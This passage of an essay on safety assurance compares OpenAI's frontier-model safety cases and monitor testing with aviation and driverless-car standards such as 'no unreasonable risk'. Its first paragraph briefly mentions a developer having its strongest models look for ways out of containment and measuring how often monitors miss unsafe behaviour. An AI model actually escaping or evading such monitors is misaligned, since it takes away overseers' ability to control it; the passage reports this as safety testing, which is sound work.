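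By 18 November, OpenAI had moved from proposing safety cases to using them, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Its models must also pass a safety review before each new stage of development or release. An internal advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. The company now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models look for ways out. It also measures how reliably monitors detect unsafe behaviour, which helps to estimate how often a monitor will miss something but cannot show that it will miss nothing.

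InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports a later proposal in which OpenAI's leaders want companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to exceed an agreed level of capability. The criteria for the first such level would focus on whether people can monitor the model. The proposal leaves open who would enforce this and what governments would do. Currently, the developer writes the assurance case, reviews it and decides whether it is good enough, which may well improve safety but is not certification.

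Bloomfield and Rushby would probably not accept the evidence either. They criticise AI assessments that speak of existential risk but rely on weak methods such as testing and red-teaming. Existential risk would call for more rigour than aircraft software does, and they suggest it might require a failure probability of about one in a trillion. No safety case for a frontier model could support that figure today.

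### Is "no unreasonable risk" a weaker promise?

International road vehicle standards define unreasonable risk as risk that society would judge unacceptable in the given context. A manufacturer can meet that standard with a car that sometimes fails in a foreseeable condition, if the failures are rare enough. The clause's wording does not allow even rare failures, so the newer standard is weaker than the clause for known conditions.

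How much weaker this standard is depends on which risks count as reasonable. The car described earlier is far safer than human drivers on average but injures someone whenever it meets one rare arrangement of roadworks. If the company knows this and could prevent the injuries by keeping its cars away from such roadworks, most assessors would presumably call the risk unreasonable. The standard protects people in this situation only if the authority examines particular hazards as well as average safety.

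Aviation authorities give the clause the bounded reading and accept some residual risk, so it offers less assurance about unlisted conditions than a passenger would guess from the wording alone. "No unreasonable risk" is a more candid promise about the unknown, because the public can tell from the wording that some risk remains.

Aviation, however, publishes numerical limits for failures. No such number defines "unreasonable", and people disagree widely about what it should be. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who thought that cutting Germany's 3,200 annual road deaths to 320 would still be a disaster if driverless cars caused them. They think the public may expect these cars to be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers. The American rate is a little over ten fatal accidents per billion miles, so at 30 miles per hour a thousandfold improvement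 would mean about one fatal accident in 3 billion hours. That is stricter than aviation's limit for a single catastrophic failure condition, and far beyond what any fleet's mileage can demonstrate.

A regulator could address much of this by publishing how much risk it accepts, which human drivers it compares the system with and which hazards it has examined separately. Otherwise, two authorities could use the same wording to approve very different levels of danger, and a manufacturer under commercial pressure would have a strong incentive to prefer the looser interpretation.
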